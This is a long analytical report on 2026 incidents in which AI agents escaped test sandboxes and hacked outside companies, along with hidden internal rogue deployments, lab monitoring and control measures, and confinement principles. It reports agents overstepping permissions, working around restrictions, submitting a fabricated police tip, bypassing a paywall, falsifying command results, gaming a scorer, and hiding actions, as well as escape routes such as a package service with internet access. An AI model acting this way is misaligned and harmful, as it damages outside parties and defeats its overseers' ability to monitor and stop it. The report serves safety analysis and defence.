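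The two organisations differ more over the newer models. Bot Mutiny reports that in Anthropic's replays, the newer models, including Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, launched the attack in at most 13% of cases. AISI found that Opus 5.5 did not attack, but that it more often wrote that it might be undergoing a safety test, so it may have held back either because it had improved or because it recognised the test.

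An outside review might help settle these questions. METR agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents for an initial eight weeks, with access to employees and to records from outside the period of the incidents. AISI is also sharing its records with METR. As of early December, METR does not appear to have published findings on either set of incidents.

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. CNN reported the Meta case in August (*An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*), and the Indian Express reported the Google case in September (*Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI*).

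### Outside the hacking exercises

Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack. AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity outside testing. The usual filters were off during the tests. Anthropic found that Fable 5's filters would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth.

The coding results give some reason for doubt. Mythos 5 was not instructed to attack anything in those tasks, yet it tried to escape its sandbox in more than half of the runs. These runs were simulations, but in October Anthropic reported milder cases on real websites.

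The October report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), describes how Claude took unintended actions on live sites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the effects minimal but suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

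In one test, Claude invented a tip about an unsolved homicide and submitted it through a form on a Philadelphia police website. Fortune identified the model as Claude Haiku 4.5, from the smallest of Anthropic's current model families, in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026). Sending the tip required no hacking skill, because anyone can fill in the form. The police marked it as spam but called the two months that Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable".

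Another case came from internal work, not a test. While helping with a statistics project, Claude got past a paywall without being asked, to collect vote counts from the state of Georgia. Here, too, it was trying to finish the job it had been given. The data were totals, and Anthropic says Claude did not reach individual voters' records or any voter registration system. This was far less serious than breaking into a company, but it shows that unsanctioned action on outside systems can also happen during internal work.

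## Could an AI run hidden copies on the lab's own servers?

In every incident described so far, people had approved the agents' work and could stop it once they understood what was happening. The developer could also turn off a hidden copy, because the weights stay on its servers, but no one there would know the copy was running. A hidden copy therefore falls between an approved agent that misuses its connection, which the developer knows is running, and a stolen model, which the developer can't stop.

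A hidden copy can be one more agent using the lab's inference servers, and it can start by accident. For example, a researcher might let an agent start twenty helpers for an experiment, but the agent starts twenty-one, and the extra one keeps running after the experiment ends. If no person knows about it, it is a small rogue deployment by METR's definition, even if the first agent only miscounted. Zvi's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) relays a similar point from AI safety researcher Nate Soares, that an AI that is careless about the agents it launches can cause a misaligned result without being misaligned at the start.

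### What the developer may not know

A lab's monitoring is incomplete even for agents it has approved. When OpenAI's internal agents ran on GPT-5.5 or a model of equal or greater ability, its monitoring could cover only about 75% to 94% of their traffic, by a METR estimate reported in Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026).

A lab may still have logs of traffic that it doesn't monitor. Anthropic excludes some internal use from its main monitoring but logs most of it, according to the passages Zvi quotes. Logs are useful only if someone searches them, and Anthropic had records of its models' intrusions for months before it did.

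Anthropic is also working towards what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would collect logs of all critical AI development work in one place and use AI to search them for misconduct by people or models. It plans to achieve this by the time automated research has doubled the pace of AI progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the doubling threshold.

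A second assumption is that every agent has an owner. An employee's account normally identifies one person, but an agent may use a login that belongs to a project or a whole test. OpenAI's agents all shared one login for the package service they took over in July. If an agent launches a second, which launches a third, the employee who started the first may never learn about the third. Zvi notes that Anthropic's August risk report discusses a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. Shlegeris defines a rogue deployment by its lack of certain safety measures, and these agents lacked them, whoever set them up.

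Finally, a lab that suspects a hidden copy has to know what to switch off. OpenAI needed nine days to find every version of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack, even though it had built and deployed them itself. The lab would have no record of a hidden copy. It could turn off all its servers, but that would halt its research and cut off its customers, so managers would want good evidence first. The lab would then have to restart the servers without letting the copy back in through a stolen password or leftover code.

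A small hidden deployment would be much harder to notice than a large one. By the estimate given earlier, a trillion-weight model needs about sixteen chips. In an imaginary fleet of 100,000 chips, one unapproved copy would occupy 0.016% of the hardware, which is easy to overlook. A thousand copies would occupy 16%, and researchers waiting for chips would soon ask about the missing capacity.

### METR's investigation of four companies

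METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, is the broadest outside study of this danger. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal model, including its raw chain of thought. They also shared unpublished information about what their models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the models were improving. The assessment ran from 16 February to 16 March. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company which unpublished facts it could disclose, and then wrote the public report.

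METR sorted its evidence into means (the harmful actions agents were able to take), motive (whether they might try to take them) and opportunity (whether an attempt could succeed despite the safeguards).

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents that could finish software projects that take human experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do. Engineering skill might be enough to start a hidden agent, but keeping it hidden would also require predicting where the lab's staff would look.

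The evidence on motive was mixed. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their permissions to finish, or to look as though they had finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

An agent could start a rogue deployment without such an ambition. In 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, Robert Wiblin describes a task in which Claude Opus 4.6 had to use an older model, GPT-3.5, but the account it was given had run out of credit. Claude noted that the scorer checked only the output, so it found a free AI model online and used that instead. Models usually work with a limited computing budget, and Wiblin thinks the main reason a model in mid-2026 might start a rogue deployment is to get more computing power.

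Anthropic reported the same tendency in its April risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. It had found that the model was willing to take misaligned actions to complete difficult tasks and that, in rare cases, earlier versions had actively tried to hide those actions. Anthropic did not think this significantly raised the risk of serious harm.

The most advanced models still had to reason in ordinary language to solve hard problems, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. Monitoring systems already in use had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, though the systems varied in quality. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring of internal agents and found weaknesses, but METR thought current models would have great difficulty exploiting them.

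METR concluded that agents at the time plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments. The agents could not have hidden a large one if the company was actively investigating, or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

Those last conditions assume that the company already suspects something. OpenAI's agents were back on the internet on 8 July, and the alert that exposed OpenAI's role in the Hugging Face attack came eleven days later. A small deployment that nobody is looking for could run for some time, even if a search would find it.

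The finding also covers models from last February and March, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to remove within months. GPT-6.2 Astra later succeeded on AISI's simulated network, which is good evidence of greater hacking ability. Because the network had no active defenders, the result is weak evidence of stealth.

### What the companies could withhold

METR acknowledges that it did not design the pilot to hold companies firmly to account. A company could withdraw without any public mention until it had approved the release of its unpublished information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. METR also admits that its need for good working relationships with the companies affected the pilot's design and some of METR's judgements.

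The companies could remove or anonymise unpublished information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions, and several details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

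METR stands by its conclusions, and the companies had no right to approve the public report, though they sometimes had that right in earlier work. The omissions probably matter less for the general finding than for judging which lab would be most likely to lose track of its agents.

METR tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but as of early December it does not appear to have published a second report. Its recent publications each cover a single company. The October study of OpenAI's monitoring was a pilot for giving outside researchers deep access to a company's systems. The November review of Anthropic's automated research also drew on extensive unpublished data, but it was not designed to look for hidden agents.

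Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) address the subject more directly in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. But they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed it, but removed nothing.

More regular checks may follow. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, notes that the heads of frontier AI companies have committed to hosting assessors with access similar to an employee's. GovAI wants these assessments to run continuously, with a detailed public report at least every quarter, and to cover the monitoring and permissions of internal agents. Continuous assessments would suit this threat better than an annual study, since a lab can change its models and their permissions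 many times a year.

### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has treated hidden copies as a separate danger since at least February 2026, when its *Risk Report* listed "persistent rogue internal deployment" separately from self-exfiltration in its discussion of sabotage by AI. The August 2026 edition replaces the heading "Sabotage" with "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" and considers eight routes to catastrophe, including rogue internal deployment, self-exfiltration, attacks on safety research and the poisoning of later models' training data.

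The August argument relies heavily on the claim that current models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", the ability to undermine oversight deliberately. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) explains that this claim is important because finding no sign of severe misalignment is a reason to think there is none, but a much weaker one if models can hide misconduct well.

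For threats it considers reversible, Anthropic argues in four steps: a misaligned model would probably make several harmful attempts, many of them would happen where monitoring covers them, the monitoring would probably catch at least one, and staff would then deal with the problem. If, for illustration, each step had a 90% chance of holding once the earlier ones had, all four would hold only about 66% of the time. Anthropic must therefore be highly confident about each step for the whole argument to be strong.

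Anthropic counts rogue internal deployment and self-exfiltration as irreversible threats, and argues that it would probably contain either one before a catastrophe. A rogue internal deployment can be irreversible even though a lab can always turn off its own servers, because the copy may already have corrupted a successor model or sent the weights elsewhere.

In April, Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as "very low", though higher than for earlier models. In its August report, Anthropic raised the general rating for misalignment to "low" and cited the recent cybersecurity incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). According to Zvi, Anthropic said that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that it had become less certain and preferred to be cautious. It also retroactively changed its February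 rating to "low".

People had approved those tests, but the incidents are also relevant to hidden copies. Models had used harmful means to finish a task, and Anthropic had missed this for months, even though its safety argument depends on noticing such behaviour. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* adds that the Hugging Face attack weakened one of Anthropic's supporting arguments. The company had expected that normal training would not produce misalignment on the scale it had deliberately produced in experiments, but it was now less sure.

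The August rating may have been too favourable. When Anthropic published the report, it had not yet reviewed the records of Mythos 5's attack on the software maintainers during AISI's tests. Nor had it yet withdrawn its mild explanation of its own incidents and described the models as reckless, which it did in September. Zvi is inclined to rate the risk "medium", but points out that these labels have no strict definitions. A move from "very low" to "low" therefore shows that Anthropic considers the risk higher than before, but not how likely it considers a catastrophe.

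The report also covered Model 2, a model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that Anthropic intended to use only internally. Outsiders can't test such a model, even though it may be the one best able to run a hidden deployment. Anthropic did review Model 2 before using it widely inside the company, and first deployed it where controls were better.

### Should labs worry more about hidden copies or stolen ones?

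Shlegeris argued in 2024 that internal rogue deployments deserve more attention than self-exfiltration. An internal copy doesn't have to get its weights past a limit on outgoing data. It also has chips and electricity from the start, and it stays close to the lab's tools, training data and next model.

The evidence since then partly supports Shlegeris. METR found small internal deployments plausible in early 2026, whereas nobody has publicly shown a model taking its own weights from a well-defended lab. In July, OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of one of the company's research clusters, access that could help an agent start unapproved work.

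The case for putting stolen weights first is that the lab may never get them back.

| | Hidden copy at the lab | Stolen copy elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | The lab supplies it unknowingly | The thief or the copy has to find it |
| Contact with the next model | Possible | Lost, unless the copy breaks back in |
| Search | The lab can inspect its own machines | The copy could be in any country |
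| Shutdown | The lab can cut the power | Somebody has to find and stop every copy |
| Damage that may remain | Altered code and models, stolen passwords, harm outside the lab | The same kinds of harm, plus further copies |

Zvi is more worried about escape than about a persistent internal deployment, at least on the evidence in the August report. Zvi thinks Anthropic would probably detect an internal deployment of the sort it describes, because the deployment would have to do so much. Zvi is not convinced that Anthropic can reliably prevent self-exfiltration in future, and sees no reason to assume that an escaped Model 2 would do little harm.

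The disagreement depends largely on how often a lab would find a hidden copy in time. Suppose hidden deployments are ten times as likely as thefts, nobody can stop a stolen copy, and both do the same damage if not stopped. Hidden deployments are then the greater danger only if the lab stops fewer than nine in ten of them. METR's finding suggests that a company actively searching for large deployments in early 2026 would have stopped more than nine in ten. A company that wasn't searching might have stopped far fewer, especially if the deployments were small.

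A hidden copy could also steal the weights, so the two threats are not as separate as this comparison treats them. A cap on outgoing data would slow the theft, but the delay helps only if somebody is watching, and nobody knows to watch a hidden copy.

For a lab worried about its own models, this is a good reason to follow Shlegeris and look for unapproved agents first. A theft would probably be harder to recover from, but finding such agents early would prevent some thefts. Early detection would do much less against a foreign intelligence agency, which can send human hackers or recruit an employee without the model's help.

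## What does keeping the weights in the lab guarantee?

The case for prioritizing stolen weights assumes that a lab keeps useful powers over a model as long as nobody else has the weights. It can stop all inference, limit the number of copies, record every output, retrain or delete the model, and prevent outsiders from training its safeguards away. Each of these powers depends on conditions that can fail even if the weights never leave the lab.

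### What each power depends on

A lab can stop all inference only if it knows every machine running the model, controls those machines and decides to act. In July 2026, OpenAI controlled its machines but didn't find the last version in its research model's family until 29 July.

Anthropic had completed a much faster shutdown a month earlier. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic concluded that it had to disable both models for every customer, and Fortune (2026) reported that the company did so late the same day. Access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5*, 2026). Cutting off customers is easier than stopping all inference, though, because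 a lab may still be running the model for its own staff.

A limit on copies works if the lab controls who can start the model and keeps count. Hidden copies would escape the count, but the limit can also fail without them, because one stored set of weights can serve a great many agents and the lab itself has reasons to start them. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a single test, and about 1,200 of them found one another without anyone copying a file. A thief with sixteen rented chips could not have run nearly as many. Keeping a model in the lab may therefore mean more agents at work, because the lab has more chips than any likely thief except a few states and large companies.

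Recording every output requires a log that covers all inference, that the model can't alter and that somebody reads. A lab that runs its own inference can reliably record what a model writes. Accurately recording what the model's commands did is harder, because that information comes from machines the model may have taken over. Some of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied had falsified the apparent results of their own commands. Their preparations were still visible in the records, and they showed no interest in disguising their chains of thought. The investigators saw no sign that any agent had erased its earlier activity by 13 July, but a small part of the activity was missing from their data.

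OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with the falsified results in the records it gave the investigators, unless the two accounts refer to different logs.

Retraining works only on versions the lab can find and replace, and only if the lab knows what to correct. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had to stop both its research model and the models derived from it. A lab may also have trained other models on a model's outputs, and deleting this "teacher" model would not change them. OpenAI now plans to test its internal teacher models for misalignment too. Deletion also destroys evidence. Even locking the research model away prevented the outside investigators from experimenting on it.

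Finally, keeping the weights in the lab prevents outsiders from retraining the model to drop its safeguards. But many safeguards are not in the weights. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, describes three layers of protection in the public version of Claude: training, which shapes the weights; separate software, which detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene; and a usage policy, which sets out what customers may not do. Someone without the weights can't undo the training. But the policy restrains only people who obey it, and whoever runs the model can leave out the software, as AISI and OpenAI did in their tests.

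Users can also jailbreak a model, which means wording requests in ways that get around its safeguards. Anthropic understood that a suspected jailbreak of Fable 5 had prompted the June order. The demonstration it reviewed turned up a few minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic suspected that no developer could yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. Keeping the weights helps here because the lab can respond to a jailbreak by improving its filters or banning accounts, neither of which it can do to a stolen copy that somebody has retrained.

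### How long the harm lasts

A simple formula helps to compare these cases:

harm ≈ harm per day × (days to detect + days to attribute + days to stop) + harm from residue

Detection ends when somebody notices that something is wrong. Attribution ends when they know whose model is responsible, and stopping ends when the model is no longer running. The last term covers whatever the model's leftover accounts, passwords and code do afterwards. A lab that holds the weights can stop the model sooner, but holding them does little by itself to speed up detection or attribution.

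| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | AISI's hacking exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the activity | 8 July, agents reach the internet | 25 July, first unsanctioned action |
| Time to the alert | 11 days | About 3 days |
| Time to attribution | 1 day | Less than an hour |
| Time to stop | 5 days, for the main model | Within an hour of the alert |
| Total | About 17 days | About 3 days |

Detection accounted for almost all of the total time at AISI. Stopping the runs in one minute instead of one hour would have shortened it by less than 2%. AISI was quick after the alert because the team running the exercise began reading the agent's records within minutes and soon found its malicious proposal on a public website. OpenAI took longer because its alert concerned activity inside its own systems, not at Hugging Face.

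Hugging Face couldn't shorten the wait by itself. According to The Decoder, it had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised its models were responsible. A victim that doesn't know whose model is attacking it can defend its own systems but can't ask the right company to turn the model off.

The formula treats the daily harm as constant, but it varied greatly in OpenAI's case. The intrusion into Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July and ended six days before OpenAI's alert. The final five days probably added little harm either, because OpenAI's responders began stopping the test less than six hours after the alert, before they had connected it with Hugging Face, and blocked it completely the next day. An earlier alert would have helped far more than a faster shutdown of the main model. If the alert had come on 9 July, the same six-hour response could have stopped the test before the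 intrusion began.

The formula can also overstate harm when a run ends by itself. Anthropic took about seven months to find its January incident, but the agent had stopped long before then.

Residue has to be counted separately because stopping the model doesn't remove it. The key that OpenAI's agents stole on 13 July still worked six days later, when agents running a different model found it. Shutting down the first model sooner after 13 July would not have disabled the key, because someone had to find it and revoke it.

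### Why theft removes the upper limit

Once someone has stolen the weights, the developer can no longer switch the model off itself. It has to find every copy and persuade or force whoever runs it to stop, which is unlikely to work against a foreign state. There is no upper limit on how long this could take, because one forgotten disk is enough to start the model again.

The total harm may still be limited. Suppose a stolen model's daily harm halves every year as defences improve and newer models overtake it. Its total harm over all future time would equal about 527 days (365 ÷ ln 2) of harm at the starting rate, or about 31 times the 17 days in OpenAI's case. The stolen model would then do more total harm than the hosted one if its starting rate were more than about 1/31 of the hosted model's rate.

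A stolen copy might well start more slowly, since it needs hardware and money. But the one-year halving time is only an illustration, and daily harm could rise for years if thieves spread new copies faster than the model becomes obsolete.

A hosted model can also do harm indefinitely if nobody notices the harm or if nobody traces it to the right lab. Its developer is better off than one whose weights were stolen only once it knows enough to act, and it must then choose to act.

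### Why a lab may leave a model running

On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the ExploitGym test could continue, although responders had already traced suspicious activity to it. The company held the weights, owned the servers and had identified the source, so it faced no technical obstacle to stopping the test.

Ambiguous evidence is a plausible explanation, because somebody has to be convinced that a shutdown is necessary even when it would disrupt little. A hacking test is supposed to produce signs of hacking, so activity that would alarm staff elsewhere can look like the test working normally. Nobody had yet traced any harm outside the company to this activity. Commercial pressure is a less likely explanation, because only a few employees used the research model and a pause would mainly have delayed some results.

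Stopping the test that day might not have prevented the intrusion. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July after repairing the package service, and agents were online again the next day. A pause helps only if staff use it to find out what the agents have been doing. OpenAI now concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI has since changed how staff should respond when they are unsure. Its monitors check agents' chains of thought and actions, and the company aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when the monitors detect something concerning. The most serious alerts reach someone at any hour, and teams are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false. OpenAI is also building tools to halt tests across the whole company, and to end them automatically if nobody responds.

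OpenAI believes that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. If so, detection would have taken at most a little over two days instead of 11. OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight, so it is probably too optimistic. The 30-minute rule is still a substantial improvement, because in June the doubtful case was allowed to continue.

Such a rule is harder to follow when the model is a successful product. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the attack, but OpenAI reports that the incident did not affect the availability of its products. OpenAI had good reasons to keep selling the model, because customers used a version with safeguards that the test version lacked, and the research model had driven nearly all of the agents. But a lab may accept weaker versions of these reasons when the model earns most of its income.

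Anthropic's June shutdown shows that a developer can turn off its best models within hours, at least when a government orders it to. This was easier because the models had been available for only three days, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026), and customers could still use older versions of Claude. Turning off a model that thousands of companies had built into their products would be much more disruptive.

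Users can become so dependent on an AI that they delay shutting it down even after deciding to stop using it. In early March 2026, the US Secretary of War designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its ban on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. But the Secretary also directed that Claude remain available to the military for up to six months, as Anthropic (2026) points out in its brief to a federal appeals court.

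Claude was then the only such model on the Pentagon's classified networks. Defense One (2026) reported that the department was asking its commands how much they used Anthropic's tools, and that it would have to check that any replacement worked as the military expected. An organisation needs to know where it uses a model to predict what will break when the model is no longer available.

Anthropic argued that the delay showed there was no real emergency. The district court also doubted that the government feared sabotage, partly because it kept negotiating with the company. Both explanations may be right, so the case is better evidence of how long it takes to replace a model than of how a government would treat one it believed was dangerous.

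Staff inside a lab can face a similar problem, because turning off all the lab's models at once would also take away some of their best tools for finding out what had gone wrong. After the July incident, OpenAI used its own models to look for weaknesses in its infrastructure, and the outside investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records.

### When other organisations hold the weights

Developers often let other organisations run their models, so the weights can leave the lab without being stolen. Those organisations then have some or all of the powers that come with the weights.

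| Where the model runs | Who can stop it directly | Who can see its outputs, besides the user |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own servers | The developer | The developer, if it keeps logs |
| Developer's servers, with an outside tester running the agent | Either organisation | Potentially both |
| Amazon's Bedrock service | Amazon | Amazon for some models, nobody for others |
| Pentagon systems | The Pentagon and its contractors | The Pentagon and its contractors |

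The Pentagon's use of Claude is the clearest example of a complete handover. The district court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a Claude model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The version for national security users has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the prompts or the scores, and the monitor can't intervene. To correct a fault in the model, Anthropic would have to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and cloud companies would test before accepting. Anthropic bans certain uses only through a term in its contract.

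Anthropic therefore has little more technical control over these copies than it would over stolen ones. It does know who has them, and the holder has good reason to keep them secure. But if a copy began to cause harm, Anthropic would depend on the Pentagon to notice and turn it off.

In a March memorandum that the district court quotes, Under Secretary of War Emil Michael warned that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. The court found that Anthropic has no access to deployed models, which addresses that concern. But a developer can still influence a model through training before handing it over.

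When a cloud company runs a developer's model, the developer can usually ask for a shutdown but can't carry it out. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers Claude and other models through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* explains that developers can't access the accounts in which AWS runs their models. In June, Anthropic had to ask AWS to revoke access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. AWS cooperated, but the shutdown depended on both companies.

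Cloud hosting can also leave the developer without a record of how its model is used. When Fable 5 launched, customers on Bedrock had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's outputs for 30 days so it could look for misuse. InfoQ reported strong objections from customers who had chosen Bedrock because their data stayed with AWS.

AWS later changed the arrangement and, according to its *Data retention*, now keeps this material for up to 30 days and may review it, but doesn't share it with Anthropic. For Claude Opus 4.8, it keeps nothing. For most OpenAI models, it keeps only the traffic that an automatic filter has flagged, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. These rules protect customers' privacy, but they may also leave an investigator with no record of what a model wrote, except perhaps one held by the customer who misused it.

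A tester can share control of a model without holding its weights. In its exercise, AISI ran the agents and ended the runs itself. Shared control can also leave nobody watching, as in the tests Irregular built for Anthropic.

Harm tends to take longer to attribute when control is divided in this way, because the organisation that sees something suspicious may not be the one that can explain it or stop it. One advantage is that a cloud company could presumably stop running a dangerous model even if its developer had too much at stake to do so. But stopping the model everywhere requires every holder to act, so it takes as long as the slowest holder takes.

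## What does limiting a model's reach guarantee?

In the incidents of 2026, agents acted against outside companies and individuals before the people running the agents knew that any outsider was involved. A limit on a model's reach helps during that time, but the ability to switch the model off doesn't. An agent with no route to a company's servers can't break into them, whatever it is trying to do, however long it runs, and whether or not anybody reads its records.

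Limiting a model's reach guarantees protection only if the limit meets two conditions. It must stop the action, which an instruction in a prompt doesn't do, and it must block every other route to the same result. The limits in Anthropic's tests didn't meet the first condition, and those in OpenAI's tests didn't meet the second.

### Six kinds of effector

| Effector | Example of a limit | What it prevents while nobody is watching | What it leaves open |
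|---|---|---|---|
| Network access | No connection beyond the sandbox | Commands to outside computers | Any permitted service with its own connection |
| Credentials | A login for one system that expires after a day | Use of the lab's other systems, or of this one after that day | Passwords that other people have left exposed |
| Code that others will run | Someone else must approve each change | Changes that go straight to thousands of machines | Harmful changes that the reviewer misses |
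| Money | A fixed budget | Losses of the lab's money above the budget | Free services, and money from elsewhere |
| People | No email or public posts | Direct contact with strangers | Staff and customers who read the output |
| Physical devices | No link to the device, or a mechanical stop | Movement beyond what the hardware allows | People and other computers that control devices |

Cutting off network access limits a model's reach the most, because so many of its other ways of acting depend on the network. Anthropic believes its own four incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been offline as intended.

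Limits on credentials cover only the ones the lab issues. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used passwords and keys that strangers had exposed online, and no rule about OpenAI's own logins would have prevented that. Expiry dates also disable some stolen copies, even if nobody finds them. The key that agents stole from OpenAI's package service on 13 July still worked on 19 July. If OpenAI had replaced the key every day, the stolen copy would have stopped working by then, though agents might have stolen a new one.

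A budget sets a firm limit on how much money an agent can waste. An agent that can spend $50 a day can waste at most $550 in the 11 days that OpenAI took to raise the alert. But a budget doesn't limit the harm the agent does with that money, and the agent may not need money at all. During its attack on the PyPI software registry, Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an email account. It tried several ways of getting money to pay for a number and failed, then found a free email provider that worked.

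Code is harder to limit, because many agents are meant to write software that other people will run. Anthropic automatically reviews changes to its infrastructure code before they take effect. Review depends on judgement, so it guarantees less than having no connection does.

Limits on physical devices are probably the firmest. A pump that can't mechanically exceed a certain rate stays below it even if an agent controls every computer in the building. These limits will matter more as agents get access to equipment. Anthropic has opened a research preview of a shared specification for agents that operate physical devices, starting with a group of scientific laboratories and manufacturers.

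An agent can also use one form of access to gain another. At Hugging Face, the agents used a network connection to reach exposed passwords, which helped them run code on the company's servers. A lab that considers each limit separately will therefore underestimate what its agents can reach.

### The confinement problem

Butler Lampson, then at Xerox, described this difficulty in *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973). A customer runs somebody else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it can't pass the data to the program's owner.

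Lampson listed ways a program might leak data. The program could save the data in a file or send a message. If the owner charged for the service, the program could encode information in the bill. It could also make the computer alternately busy and idle, and another program could read the pattern from the changes in speed. Lampson called this last kind of channel covert because nobody had designed it to carry information.

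Total isolation, which forbids a confined program to call any other program, solves the problem but rules out most useful work. Lampson therefore proposed a weaker rule that lets a confined program call another program only if that program is trustworthy or is itself confined. Otherwise, the confined program can leak information through the other one.

Lampson was worried about programs leaking secrets, whereas the danger from an agent is mostly in the commands it sends. This makes the problem somewhat easier, because a covert channel that carries a few bits is useless for attacking a company unless somebody at the other end is listening and willing to act. The most worrying channels lead to a computer or person that will respond without any prior arrangement.

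OpenAI's package service was such a channel. OpenAI had meant it to reduce the agents' direct internet access and make their work more reliable. In its first account of the incident, OpenAI described the result as a "highly isolated environment". Although the agents were confined, the service could reach the internet because it had to fetch new packages.

On 9 July, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, as they were designed to, but the agent then got out through the package service.

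Under Lampson's rule, OpenAI had to either trust the service to do nothing except fetch packages or confine it too. It trusted the service, which had flaws that nobody knew about. To confine it, staff could have filled it with approved packages and disconnected it from the internet. Agents might still have left one another messages there, but they couldn't have used it to reach Hugging Face. If a package was missing, the agents would have had to wait for a person to add it.

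A lab can apply the same reasoning to any agent by listing everything the agent may contact, then everything those systems may contact, and so on until the list stops growing. With the package service, the second step already included the whole internet.

### Least privilege

The other classic piece of advice is the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). It holds that every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job. Its main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, so it applies even when nobody has bad intentions. If a privilege is misused, investigators also have fewer programs to examine, because few could have misused it. In the earlier formula for harm, the principle can reduce both the harm per day and the time to attribution.

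The agents' job required them to read certain packages. Their shared login also let them write to the service, which made the first message board possible. With read-only access, they would have had to find a flaw to leave a note. OpenAI removed the shared login from new work in early July, but agents soon found another way in.

Saltzer and Schroeder also advised designers to minimise the machinery that many users share, because anything shared is a possible path for information between users. This second principle fits the case even better, because OpenAI meant to keep its agents apart but gave them all the same package service.

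The more services an agent can contact, the more likely it is that at least one has a flaw that would let the agent out. Suppose that each service independently has a 2% chance of containing such a flaw, unknown to its operators. The chance of at least one flaw is then 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, with 20 services, and about 6% with three. The 2% figure is invented, but the comparison holds for any small chance of a flaw. An agent that works for days is also more likely than a busy employee to find whatever flaws exist.

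Least privilege requires someone to know in advance what access a job requires, which is hard when the job is open-ended research. It also doesn't prevent an agent from doing harm with the privileges it needs. An agent that maintains a payment system must be able to change the system, so it can also break it. For such cases, researchers are studying how people and more trusted systems can oversee the work of models that nobody fully trusts.

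### Why people count as effectors

An AI with no tools and no network connection can still influence the people who read its output. This was the central problem in an older debate about "boxing", which means confining an AI so that it can affect the world only through a narrow, supervised channel.

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, examined the most modest version, an oracle AI that only answers questions. They considered sealing it off physically, restricting the form of its answers and resetting it between questions so that it couldn't pursue a long plan. They concluded that an oracle would probably be safer than an AI free to act but could still be dangerous, partly because a sufficiently capable one might manipulate the people who questioned it. In Lampson's terms, those people are an unconfined service that the AI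 may use.

In the best-known attempt to test this danger, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky played a boxed AI in text conversations with volunteers, starting in 2002. The volunteers were supposed to keep the AI in its box, but Yudkowsky reported persuading three of five to let it out. This is weak evidence, because there were few games, the participants chose to take part, and Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret. It does suggest that people's confidence that they can resist persuasion is a poor guide to whether they will.

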